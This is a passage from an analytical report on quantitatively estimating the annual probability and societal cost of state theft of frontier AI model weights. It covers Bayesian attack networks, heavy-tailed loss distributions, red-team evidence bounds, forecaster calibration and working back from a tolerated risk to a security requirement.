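The experts never estimate what happens after a failed step, because the failure ends the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the network "somewhat underparameterized" for this reason. The network gives the overall chance of success but can't give the chance of one step succeeding given another. In the four-node example, an analyst with the same gap would have the 80% and 60% that apply when the attacker controls the identity system, but not the 10% and 5% that apply when it is intact, and so could not work out what a monitoring failure implied about access.

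The researchers also asked experts to condition each step only on the one before it, reasoning that this gives the same total. It does if every expert takes success at one step to mean that all earlier steps succeeded. An expert who considers only the previous step will give too low an answer. In the example with elite teams, using 33% for both the second and third controls gives 1.1% instead of the correct 1.7%.

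The calculation keeps some dependence because each simulation run takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about both frequency and success stays pessimistic about both. But Murray and colleagues say they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. They mention two remedies, a common parent node, such as the attacker's skill, and a copula, which is a function that makes variables rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. They left copulas out for simplicity, and using one would also require experts to estimate how strongly the variables are related.

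In the ransomware estimates, the number of attempts and the success rate also depend on each other. The researchers estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, based partly on a figure of 350 that they got by dividing an estimated 35 successful attacks a year by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same 35 successes would imply 700 attempts. A simulation that draws the number of attempts and the success rate independently will sometimes combine many attempts with a high success rate, which is unlikely given the estimated number of successes.

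The method also has rules, called gates, for combining alternative routes. An OR gate applies when the attacker can try every route, and a CHOICE gate applies when trying one rules out the others. In the earlier example, where two routes have success rates of 30% and 25%, an OR gate gives 47.5%, and a CHOICE gate gives 30% if the attacker picks the better route. Many Bayesian networks add a "leak" to an OR gate, which is a small probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. Zero is hard to justify for state attackers with unknown methods. An illustrative leak of 5% would raise the 47.5% to about 50%, but it would raise a 1% chance of success to about 6%, so the size of the leak matters most for well-defended developers.

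### Applying the method to weight theft

SaferAI's networks model AI-assisted attacks on typical members of a class of victims. Weight theft targets one particular company, with or without help from AI, so several parts of the method would have to change.

The researchers decided against mapping a specific network in detail, partly because no single network could represent thousands of companies. An AI developer has only its own network to model, so it can include the shared identity system, the shared cloud provider and its administrators' actual permissions. It should also link the year's operations through these nodes, since the operations all meet the same defences. SaferAI's method avoids steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, but a developer would need to include some of them.

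The steps would also differ. For ransomware against a smaller company, the baseline chances of success are:

| Step | Most likely value |
| --- | --- |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping a channel open | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |

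Multiplying these gives 8%, close to the running example's invented 10%. The agreement doesn't support the 10%, because the 8% describes a criminal gang attacking a company with basic security. The 8% is also very uncertain. Multiplying the low ends of the researchers' baseline ranges gives 0.2%, and the high ends give 47%.

A weight-theft model would drop the ransomware model's encryption and ransom steps and add a step for obtaining the decryption keys. It would also need a step for keeping access over time, which the ransomware model omits. Ransomware gangs often finish within a day, but a cap on outgoing traffic can make copying the weights take weeks. Avoiding detection over that period should have its own node, whereas the ransomware model spreads it across the other steps. Insiders and physical theft would need separate routes.

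The attackers counted would be a handful of states rather than criminal gangs. AI ability would become one of several causes, with arrows to the attackers' speed and skill and to the developer's defences. SaferAI's models hold those defences fixed.

None of the nine scenarios could be applied to an AI developer just by changing the labels. The espionage scenario has the right aim, but its target is a contractor's design files and source code. The scenario about sabotaging a regional utility has a more relevant pairing of attacker and defences. Its attacker is OC4 and its target is at about SL3 or just below, which is also where reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic. But that attacker wants to cut off power rather than copy a very large file unnoticed.

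### Where the conditional probabilities would come from

A developer can check many of the arrows in a Bayesian network without estimating anything. For example, its engineers can find out whether the monitoring system accepts logins from the main identity system, and whether the same administrators control both.

The developer can estimate some of the probabilities with tests. To estimate how often monitoring fails once an attacker controls the identity system, it can give a hired attack team that control and see whether anyone notices. This costs much less than having the team break in first, and it measures joint failures that separate tests of each control would miss. The results would still be rough. If monitoring missed six of ten such exercises, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 80%, which would put the chance of theft in the four-node example between 6% and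 13%. A hired team may also lack the tools of a state attacker, and its ten attempts may resemble one another.

An analyst would have to estimate the chance that a state takes over the identity system mainly from expert judgment and past intrusions at other companies. This number also matters most in the example. Raising it from 20% to 30% would raise the chance of theft from 10% to 15%, while doubling the chance of access when the identity system is intact, from 10% to 20%, would add only 0.4 percentage points. An analyst can make this kind of comparison with rough guesses before deciding which questions to put to an expert panel.

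Large networks quickly require too many estimates. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. If each cause can produce the effect on its own, the analyst can use a "noisy OR" gate, which needs only six: one for each cause and one for the chance that the effect occurs when none of them is present. But this gate assumes that the causes act independently, so it would miss the danger from two weaknesses that are harmful only in combination. Murray and colleagues report that the experts needed up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, even without a full set of conditional probabilities.

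Nuclear operators pool their records of equipment that failed together, so each can estimate β for its own plant using failures at many others. AI developers could likewise pool records of incidents and exercises in which several controls failed at once. They would need to record which controls failed and what those controls had in common. They would also need to protect the shared records, since a list of common weaknesses would be very useful to a thief.

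## Estimating the loss from a stolen model

The expected yearly loss is the expected number of thefts a year multiplied by the average loss from each. In the running example, an illustrative four operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success, give 0.4 expected thefts a year. If the average theft cost $500 million (also illustrative), the expected loss would be $200 million a year. The average loss is even harder to estimate than the frequency. It depends on whose losses the analyst counts, and a few extreme cases may account for most of it.

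### Who bears the loss

The developer keeps its own copy of the model, so its loss doesn't include the cost of training. It has to pay for its response to the theft, and it may lose customers. Many might leave if a rival company sells access to the model, but few will if an intelligence agency uses the copy in secret.

Legal liability is hard to predict. In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, held a roundtable with about fifty experts, who noted that it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI system fails or someone misuses it (*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, 2026).

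The developer's home state loses part of its lead over other states. Many of the roundtable's participants thought stolen weights would help even a rival that already seemed close. This loss is easier to express in months than in dollars. Suppose one country's developers are nine months ahead and a rival state steals their newest model. The rival catches up immediately, but it may not know how to build the next model, so the gap can reopen. If it also stole the algorithmic secrets, it could keep up for longer.

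The public bears the harm if somebody runs the model without safeguards, for example to help make a biological weapon. The company's accounts, like FAIR, count this harm only as far as it costs the company money, and shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a theft did $5 trillion of harm and the developer was worth $100 billion (illustrative figures), its accounts would show at most a fiftieth of the harm. They would not show the state's lost lead, because nobody can charge the company for it.

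### What the thief does with the copy

Most of these losses occur only if the thief can run the model, which takes the architecture, some engineering skill and enough chips. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 15 Nvidia H200s, a chip from 2024, and a well-funded criminal gang could rent that many. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, so a shortage would limit a rival company's sales much more than it would limit a spy agency's hacking. Safeguards trained into the model are only a small obstacle, because a thief can remove them with further training, as Nevo explains in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published.

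The analyst then has to estimate how soon the thief would have had an equally good model without the theft. The loss is only the difference between what happens after the theft and what would have happened without it. A state with strong developers of its own might gain a few months, while a criminal gang that could never train a frontier model would otherwise have to wait until somebody published an equally good one.

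The thief may use the copy, share it, sell it or lose it to another thief. The roundtable's participants worried about groups that lack the infrastructure to train a frontier model but could turn a stolen one into a weapon. If whoever holds the copy has an illustrative 10% chance of losing it each year, the chance of losing it within five years is 41%, though the model would probably be obsolete after five years. RAND notes that when developers publish a model's weights themselves, guarding the remaining copies is pointless. The same is true if stolen weights become freely available online.

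### How quickly a stolen copy loses its value

Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, give a rough idea of how long a thief's advantage would last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

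Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests. If so, the longer figure is more accurate.

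Suppose a stolen copy gives a rival an advantage worth v a month at first, and that this falls in a straight line to zero over T months, when a free model catches up. The total is:

value of the copy = v × T / 2

With an illustrative v of $100 million, the copy is worth $150 million if the lag is three months and $450 million if it is nine months. A thief who obtains it halfway through the lag gets a quarter of the total, because both the monthly advantage and the time left have halved. A thief who takes a model three months before its release gets three extra months, which doubles the value if the lag after release is also three months. If the developer never releases the model, rivals can't distil it, so they may take even longer to catch up.

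The danger from misuse follows a different schedule. Nevo is right that a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer builds a better one, because the better one has safeguards. But once anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, the stolen copy adds little to the danger that already exists. The theft harms the public by giving attackers a head start of some months, during which they have an ability that defenders had expected more time to prepare for.

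### The Pareto law

These calculations produce typical losses, but when losses are heavy-tailed, a few extreme cases account for most of the total. In the first half of 2026, data breaches in the United States affected at least 343 million people, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). One of the 1,969 breaches, at the school software system Canvas, made up nearly 80% of that figure. The average breach affected about 174,000 people including Canvas and about 35,000 without it.

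The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law. For a loss L with a minimum of m:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer if α = 2, but only five times rarer if α = 0.7.

The mean of a positive quantity is the area under the curve of P(L > x). Up to m that area is m itself, since every loss exceeds the minimum. Beyond m it is:

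∫ (m/x)^α dx, from m to infinity

If α is above 1, this area is m / (α − 1), and the mean is αm / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the area grows without limit and the mean is infinite. Dividing the losses into bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, shows why. With α = 1, losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the one before, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, and the number of bands is unlimited. With α = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one before.

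### What studies of cyber losses found

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) examined 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008 in which organisations lost personal records. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a Pareto law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution was the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions, and it barely changed over time. An α of 0.7 implies an infinite mean if nothing limits the size of a breach.

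In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) instead fitted a curve to breaches of every size, using 2,253 American cases from 2005 to 2015. The best fit was a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A log-normal always has a finite mean. For malicious breaches, their estimates imply a mean of about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median of 3,141. Edwards and colleagues also reported that the tail of their log-normal was indistinguishable from the earlier power law. The two studies' estimates therefore differ more for breaches larger than any so far than for those that have already happened.

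That disagreement can be very large in dollars. The Cyentia Institute, a US research firm, studies publicly reported losses from security incidents. Its *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports a median loss of $603,000 and a 95th percentile of $32 million for 2015 to 2024. A log-normal curve and a Pareto curve can both pass through those two points.

| Chance that a loss is larger | Log-normal | Pareto (α = 0.58) |
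| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $603,000 | $603,000 |
| 5% | $32 million | $32 million |
| 1% | $166 million | $510 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $27 billion |
| Mean | $11 million | Infinite |

The mean of the reported losses is $14 million, close to the log-normal's mean. But this is weak evidence against the Pareto curve, because any finite set of losses has a finite average.

Another possibility is a heavy tail with a maximum, which makes the mean finite. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, estimated that α had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, making the tail heavier, but that no breach could exceed about 200 million records. However, hackers had already taken data on nearly three billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, though the full number became public only in 2017. In the simplest version of the model, with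 a fixed α of 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million, the average large breach is 3.1 million records. Raising the maximum to three billion raises the average to about 15 million.

Record counts may overstate how heavy the tail of dollar losses is. Edwards and colleagues cite a model in which cost grows with the number of records to the power of 0.76. An α of 0.7 for records then becomes 0.7 / 0.76, or 0.92, for dollars. Given the margin of error in the 0.7, the true value for dollars could be above or below 1. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases and also found lighter tails for money than for records, though α was still below 1 in most cases. In one database, 2,476 malicious incidents had a median loss of $150,000 and a mean of $17.8 million.

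The studies also disagree about whether losses have grown. Eling and colleagues found no significant change in the severity of losses, while the Cyentia Institute found that the median loss had risen 15-fold since 2008. For system intrusions, the category closest to weight theft, the 90th percentile loss in the institute's data fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* criticises earlier studies for relying on public databases that nobody can show to be complete or representative.

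### Why a simulated average may not settle

The average from a Monte Carlo simulation ordinarily becomes more accurate as the number of runs increases. If α is below 1, the average keeps growing instead, because a longer simulation is more likely to include an enormous loss. With α = 0.7, 100 times as many runs typically give an average about seven times higher. Two analysts who run the same model the same number of times can also get very different averages, depending on the largest loss each draws.

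No real loss is infinite, so an analyst can impose a cap, but the cap then largely determines the average. Suppose, for illustration, that losses follow a Pareto law with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million. If the analyst counts every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion, the average is $24 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion raises the average to $208 million.

Quantiles don't have this problem. In the same example, the median is $2.7 million, the 95th percentile is $72 million and the 99th is $720 million, whichever cap the analyst chooses. An exceedance curve shows many quantiles at once by plotting the chance that the loss will exceed each amount. The far end of the curve is still uncertain, but an error there can multiply the average without affecting the rest of the curve.

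Even a finite average can mislead. The insurance modelling firm Verisk estimates that natural catastrophes will cost insurers an average of $171 billion a year worldwide, but says this isn't a prediction for any particular year.

Another option is to model ordinary and extreme losses separately. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) distinguishes "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". Earlier slides, *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), explain the method, which fits a common loss distribution below a chosen threshold and a generalised Pareto distribution above it. This prevents thousands of small incidents from determining the shape of the tail, but fitting the tail still requires some extreme losses.

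### Scenarios for a stolen frontier model

The data contain no losses from a stolen frontier model. Ordinary breaches are a poor substitute because their size is limited by different factors. A breach can't expose more records than the victim holds, and Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew with the size of the organisation. The harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do and who gets it, and a small developer could own a very dangerous one. The recorded losses are also mostly direct costs, such as incident response and lawsuits. The Cyentia Institute warns that indirect costs are often missing, and those include most of the harm to states and the public.

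Breach data may be useful for estimating the cost of the developer's response. For companies with revenue above $10 billion, Cyentia Institute estimates a median loss of $2.2 million and a 95th percentile of $266 million. The data also suggest that state attacks cause larger losses. The institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* covers 103 of the largest losses over five years. State-affiliated attackers caused one in five of these events but 43% of the total loss, and the NotPetya worm alone caused nearly 20%.

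For the rest, the analyst has to list what could happen to the copy and estimate the chance of each outcome and the loss it would cause. The figures below are illustrative. Each theft belongs in the row for its worst consequence, so that the chances add up to 100%.

| Worst consequence of the theft | Chance, given a theft | Loss to the developer | Loss to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thief never runs the copy | 30% | $50 million | $50 million |
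| A state uses it for research and products | 45% | $500 million | $2 billion |
| A state uses it for cyberattacks | 20% | $500 million | $10 billion |
| The copy spreads and criminals misuse it | 4.9% | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Someone uses it in a catastrophic attack | 0.1% | $100 billion | $5 trillion |

The average theft costs the developer about $540 million and everyone together about $10.4 billion, or 19 times as much. Nearly half of the $10.4 billion comes from the catastrophic attack, which follows only one theft in a thousand. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 0.1% chance of that attack from a 1% chance. At 1%, the average loss to everyone would rise to about $55 billion, assuming the chance that the thief never runs the copy fell by the same 0.9 percentage points.

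The exceedance curve shows where that uncertainty matters. With the running example's 0.4 expected thefts a year, the annual chance of at least one theft that costs more than a given amount is:

1 − e^(−0.4 × P(L > x))

| Loss to everyone from one theft | Annual chance if catastrophe follows 0.1% of thefts | If it follows 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any amount | 33% | 33% |
| More than $1 billion | 24% | 25% |
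| More than $5 billion | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| More than $20 billion | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| More than $1 trillion | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Two analysts who disagree about trillion-dollar losses could therefore agree that a theft costing more than $5 billion has about a 10% chance of happening each year. A government could plan its response to a theft of that size without resolving their disagreement.

A single quantile would not show how likely or costly a catastrophe is. In 95% of years, no theft costs more than $10 billion, whether catastrophe follows 0.1% or 1% of thefts and whether it costs $5 trillion or $50 trillion. A developer or government that reports a 95th percentile should therefore also publish the scenarios beyond it and the probability it assigned to each.

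## How far the estimates can be tested

An estimate of the probability of theft can be defensible in four ways. It can be calibrated, meaning that thefts happen about as often as predicted. It can be reproducible, meaning that independent analysts with the same evidence reach roughly the same figure. Its assumptions can be open to inspection. It can change appropriately with new evidence, for example by rising when a control turns out not to work. An estimate may have some of these qualities without the others. Two analysts who share a spreadsheet can agree on 10% and both be wrong, and an expert with an excellent record may be unable to explain their estimates.

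### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques and assumptions from economics and reliability theory, but the assumptions had little support in real systems, and researchers had seldom compared the methods with data. Shostack (2010), in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that Verendel's target, the idea that numbers can represent security "correctly", was too broad. Shostack compared security to health, which no number correctly represents either, though many aspects of it are worth measuring.

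Woods and Böhme (2021) surveyed research on cyber harm in *SoK* and showed that simple comparisons can easily mislead. In such comparisons, organisations that spent more on security or applied updates had more compromises, perhaps because attractive targets spend more and are attacked more often. Once studies accounted for threat and exposure, measures of security helped explain which organisations were compromised. But Woods and Böhme concluded that an answer to the question of which interventions reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence".

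Insurers have better data because a claim usually means a real loss. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. In one, by the insurance broker Marsh, companies that had hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. In another, a company's revenue predicted claims better than any other factor. Models of common incidents can therefore be checked against claims data, but there is no comparable record for state theft of model weights.

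Insurance prices are weaker evidence because they reflect what insurers expect. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, inferred the probability of cyber losses from the price lists of 26 insurers. One list charges a retailer with $50 million in revenue $4,964 for $1 million of cover. Unless the insurer expects to lose money, it must think the chance of a loss that uses up the cover is below 0.5%. Estimates varied widely between insurers, but combined they gave a retailer of that size a 2.3% chance a year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million.

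*A System to Calculate Cyber-Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) compares its model's estimates with the actual loss at one organisation. A single loss can discredit a model that gave it almost no chance, but it can't show that events the model rates at 1% happen 1% of the time. More recent work has not solved this problem, and according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), American policymakers still lack reliable measures of whether cybersecurity is getting better or worse.

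Security judgements can be scored when there are many cases. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* counts known failures among the products of three processes for choosing cryptographic designs. The failure rates were higher than one might expect and differed between the processes in an unexpected way. The true rates could be higher still, because some weaknesses may be undiscovered.

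### What a red team can prove

A developer can create its own outcomes by hiring a red team, a group that attacks the company with its permission. Suppose the team carries out n independent operations and never obtains the weights. The highest success probability that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below applies that bound to the running example's illustrative four state operations a year, assuming that they are independent.

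| Red-team operations without a theft | Upper 95% bound on p | Annual probability of theft at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Ten failed operations are consistent with the example's invented p of 10%, which would produce ten failures in a row 35% of the time. To show that p is 0.5% or less, the developer needs about 600 operations without a theft, which would take 50 years at one a month. One theft would raise that number to about 950 operations.

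Even this assumes, wrongly, that the exercises are independent draws from the attacks a leading state would make. A team tends to reuse its tools and routes, and the developer repairs whatever the last exercise exposed. If the results of any two exercises had a correlation of only 0.1 (an illustrative figure), 600 exercises would carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

A hired team also can't do everything a spy agency can. It has weeks instead of years, it probably lacks the agency's stock of zero-days, and it can't legally blackmail an engineer. Suppose, for illustration, that half of state operations use methods closed to the team, and that those operations succeed 20% of the time. Then p is at least 10%, no matter how many exercises the team fails.

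*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study with a similar problem, which tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. Researchers drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 could affect four hypothetical companies. The controls at least partly mitigated all but two of the 137, or 98.5%. Real attackers choose which vulnerabilities to exploit, so they would look for the two that the controls did not mitigate.

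A red team's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If a small team working under a legal contract can copy the weights in a month, a state with a hundred people and a year very probably can too, at least until the developer closes the route the team used.

### How many forecasts a calibration test needs

Analysts could instead test the forecaster. Suppose the events that one forecaster gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, while those that another gives a 1% chance happen 3% of the time. Over 260 independent forecasts of 1%, an average of 2.6 events should occur for the first forecaster and 7.8 for the second. A reasonable rule is to reject a forecaster if six or more events occur. This wrongly rejects the first forecaster about 5% of the time and correctly rejects the second about 79% of the time. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes just over 500 forecasts.

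A forecaster who gave a yearly probability for each of ten AI developers would need 26 years to make 260 forecasts. The forecasts wouldn't be independent, because the same states attack all ten companies and a flaw in software they share could expose them at the same time.

Undetected thefts also make this slow test misleading. If only one theft in five becomes known (the illustrative rate used earlier), the events to which the bad forecaster assigned 1% will appear to happen 0.6% of the time, when they actually happen 3% of the time. The forecaster will therefore look slightly too pessimistic despite understating the risk threefold.

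A forecaster's long record on other questions would help only if their skill carries over to predicting the theft of weights or secrets. Ordinary phishing and ransomware attacks produce hundreds of outcomes a year, so a test could identify forecasters who are badly calibrated even on these common attacks. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated on state operations.

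### Agreement between analysts

No published study appears to have measured how closely independent analysts agree when they apply FAIR to the same case. The nearest evidence comes from *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments* (Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, 2018), in which 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated 23 threats to a fictional company's payment software. The study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean that one person's rating is almost no guide to another's. For a single rater's judgement of probability, agreement was low, with 95% intervals running from 0.03 to 0.28 across the versions of the test.

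Agreement was low partly because 79% of the ratings were 5% or lower, which left little variation between threats for the raters to agree about. The lowest band was "less than 1%", which would hide most disagreements about rare thefts, since raters who meant 0.9% and 0.001% would choose the same answer. Averages over all 14 raters were more stable, scoring between 0.33 and 0.85. Splitting each threat into parts, such as the attacker, the weakness and the asset, didn't improve agreement overall. FAIR relies on similar splitting, so it may not make analysts agree either.

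The same difficulty arises outside computer security. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, found that only four of 14 experienced pilots qualified as reliable judges, and that ten accident investigators showed low to moderate agreement about 12 real events.

Analysts agree more when they score something concrete against a fixed rubric. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people rated threats this way, and 92.5% of their ratings led to the same severity band as the original assessor's. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time, but two people choosing scores at random would be within one level 62.5% of the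 time.

Those two assessors disagreed most when a company's documents described a control but there was no evidence of it to inspect. Analysts could easily disagree in the same way about an AI developer whose written policy requires two people to approve access to the weights. One might count the policy as a control, while another would want to see the system refuse a request that only one person has approved.

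### Inspection and new evidence

None of the methods has a record of matching outcomes for weight theft. They differ more on the other standards.

| Method | Do analysts agree? | Can outsiders inspect it? | Does it respond to evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security levels | Reviewers and Anthropic disagree about SL3 | Partly, because developers withhold details of their controls | Only if the evidence moves the developer to another level |
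| FAIR | Unknown | Yes, if the analyst publishes the inputs | Only when the analyst changes the inputs |
| Base rates | Yes, once they agree on a reference class | Yes | Slowly, and hardly at all to a new control |
| Expert panels | Poorly as individuals, better as groups | Only if the experts can give their reasons | Only when the panel meets again |
| Bayesian networks | Unknown | Yes, though the tables can be very large | Automatically, but correctly only if the structure is right |

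An analyst can test a model before any theft occurs by giving it invented evidence and checking how its estimate changes. In the earlier illustrative example, p is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, with an average of 10%. If a red team were as capable as the state, the chance that ten of its operations would all fail would be 82% if p is 2% and 14% if p is 18%. Ten failures should then lower the average to 4.3%. Because the red team is less capable than the state, the correct estimate is somewhere between 4.3% and 10%. An estimate that stays at 10% gives the exercises no weight, while a drop to 1% gives them too much.

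Touzet and colleagues recommend updating models of AI risk with incidents and red-team results as well as capability evaluations. For weight theft, an analyst should ideally write down in advance how much each result would change the estimate. Otherwise, the analyst can easily treat a failed red-team attack as proof of safety and a successful one as a problem already fixed.

### Quantities that a developer can measure

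Many inputs to the annual probability can be tested because they describe common events. Suppose a developer sends an imitation phishing email to 1,000 employees and 30 of them enter their passwords. The rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 4%. An attacker needs only one password, so the analyst has to convert this rate into the chance that at least one person enters theirs. If the attacker emails 50 people and they respond independently, that chance is 78%.

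Time to detection matters especially for weights, because copying them can take weeks under a cap on outgoing traffic. Suppose a red team that starts inside the network makes 20 attempts to send out a dummy file under such a cap, and the security staff notice every attempt in time. The upper 95% bound on the chance that they would miss any given attempt is then 14%.

Testing stages separately makes the evidence seem stronger. If three stages each passed 20 such tests, multiplying their bounds would give a success probability of about 0.3%, whereas 60 complete operations without a theft would show only that it was below about 5%. The lower figure depends entirely on assuming that the stages fail independently. The developer can't check that assumption by testing stages separately, so it also needs some complete exercises, even if there are too few to measure p.

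A control's failure rate also depends on the setting in which it is measured. In the studies that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers, requiring a second proof of identity at login reduced compromises of Microsoft accounts by 99%. For Google accounts, device-based checks stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. When Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, requiring a second proof of identity was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. Patchy use within a company and more capable attackers could both explain the weaker results. Using the 99% figure to model theft by a state would probably produce a far too optimistic estimate.

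Developers could pool such measurements without revealing their weaknesses to one another. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues describe in *Mind the Gap* how cryptographic methods can calculate totals for a group of companies while keeping each company's data secret.

Measurements can also help analysts choose between rival models. Suppose one model predicts that monitoring will catch 90% of intrusions and another predicts 50%. If it catches six of ten, that result is about 18 times as likely under the second model. An analyst who had thought the two equally plausible should now strongly prefer the second, though both could still be wrong about how often states attack. (These figures are illustrative too.)

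Sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, shows which inputs are worth measuring. It can't show whether the risk model omits a way to steal the weights, and comparing two risk models won't help if both omit it.

### Explicit guesses and false authority

The annual probability of theft is therefore largely untestable for now, and people disagree about whether to state it anyway. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate most models, but argue that a number at least makes it easier to notice when a model is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have reason to investigate, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong.

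A developer that never states a probability of theft still implies one when it decides what to spend on security. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million, and its board declines to spend $20 million a year on a control that would halve the risk. If the board is weighing only expected costs, it is acting as though the annual probability of theft were below about 8%. If these figures are written down, a security engineer who thinks the probability is 30% can object.

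The FAIR Institute's *Analysts Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (2025) argues more modestly that an analysis need only reduce uncertainty enough for a decision, not predict the future. That is reasonable if the analysis does reduce uncertainty, but splitting a guess about theft into six guesses adds no information about the attackers. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a practitioner's critique, questions whether breaking a large problem into small ones reduces uncertainty.

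Critics also worry about how readers use the result. A figure of 9.3% from 10,000 simulation runs looks like a measurement, even if its most important input was one person's guess. In *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, Verendel cites experiments in which people didn't handle quantitative information rationally, and suggests that this may distort security decisions. The FAIR Institute itself warns, in *4 tips to reality check a FAIR quantitative risk analysis*, that results can be "worse than useless" when analysts don't follow the process.

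Untestable numbers are also easy to manipulate. Assuming four operations a year for illustration, an analyst who sets p at 2% gets an annual probability of 8%, and one who sets it at 18% gets 55%. If the evidence can't rule out either value, a developer that wants a low figure can get one without lying. Vague words can be manipulated too, but readers are less likely to mistake them for a measurement.

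The case for explicit numbers is therefore strong when readers can see and challenge the inputs, but weak when they see only the result. If a developer has to keep its inputs secret, it could let an outside reviewer examine them and publish the reviewer's range alongside its own. A range such as "between 8% and 55%, depending mainly on a success rate that nobody has measured" is awkward in a board paper, but readers are less likely to misread it than a single figure of 33%.

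## From estimated probability to security requirement

Whether a developer's estimated annual probability of theft is low enough depends on what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Once somebody has decided that, an analyst can run the earlier formulas in reverse to find how well the developer must protect its weights.

### Working backwards from a tolerated risk

1. Choose a risk tolerance, T, which is the highest annual probability of catastrophe that the decision-maker will accept.
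2. Divide T by q, the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. This gives the highest acceptable annual probability of theft.
3. Divide that by λ, the expected number of operations a year.
4. The result is the highest acceptable chance that a single operation succeeds:

required p ≈ T / (q × λ)

Suppose the developer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a catastrophe from theft, and a theft has a 5% chance of leading to one. The developer can then accept at most a 2% chance of theft a year. The running example has four state operations a year, so each can have at most about a 0.5% chance of success. The example's p is 10%, so the developer would have to make success 20 times less likely. All these figures are illustrative.

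Plain division is slightly wrong when the acceptable probability of theft is large. The formula used earlier, 1 − e^(−λp), gives a better version:

required p = −ln(1 − T/q) / λ

The table keeps the illustrative tolerance and the four operations, and changes only q.

| Chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of theft in a year | Highest acceptable chance of success per operation |
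| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

(If each theft in a year carried its own separate 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the first requirement would be 5.0%.)

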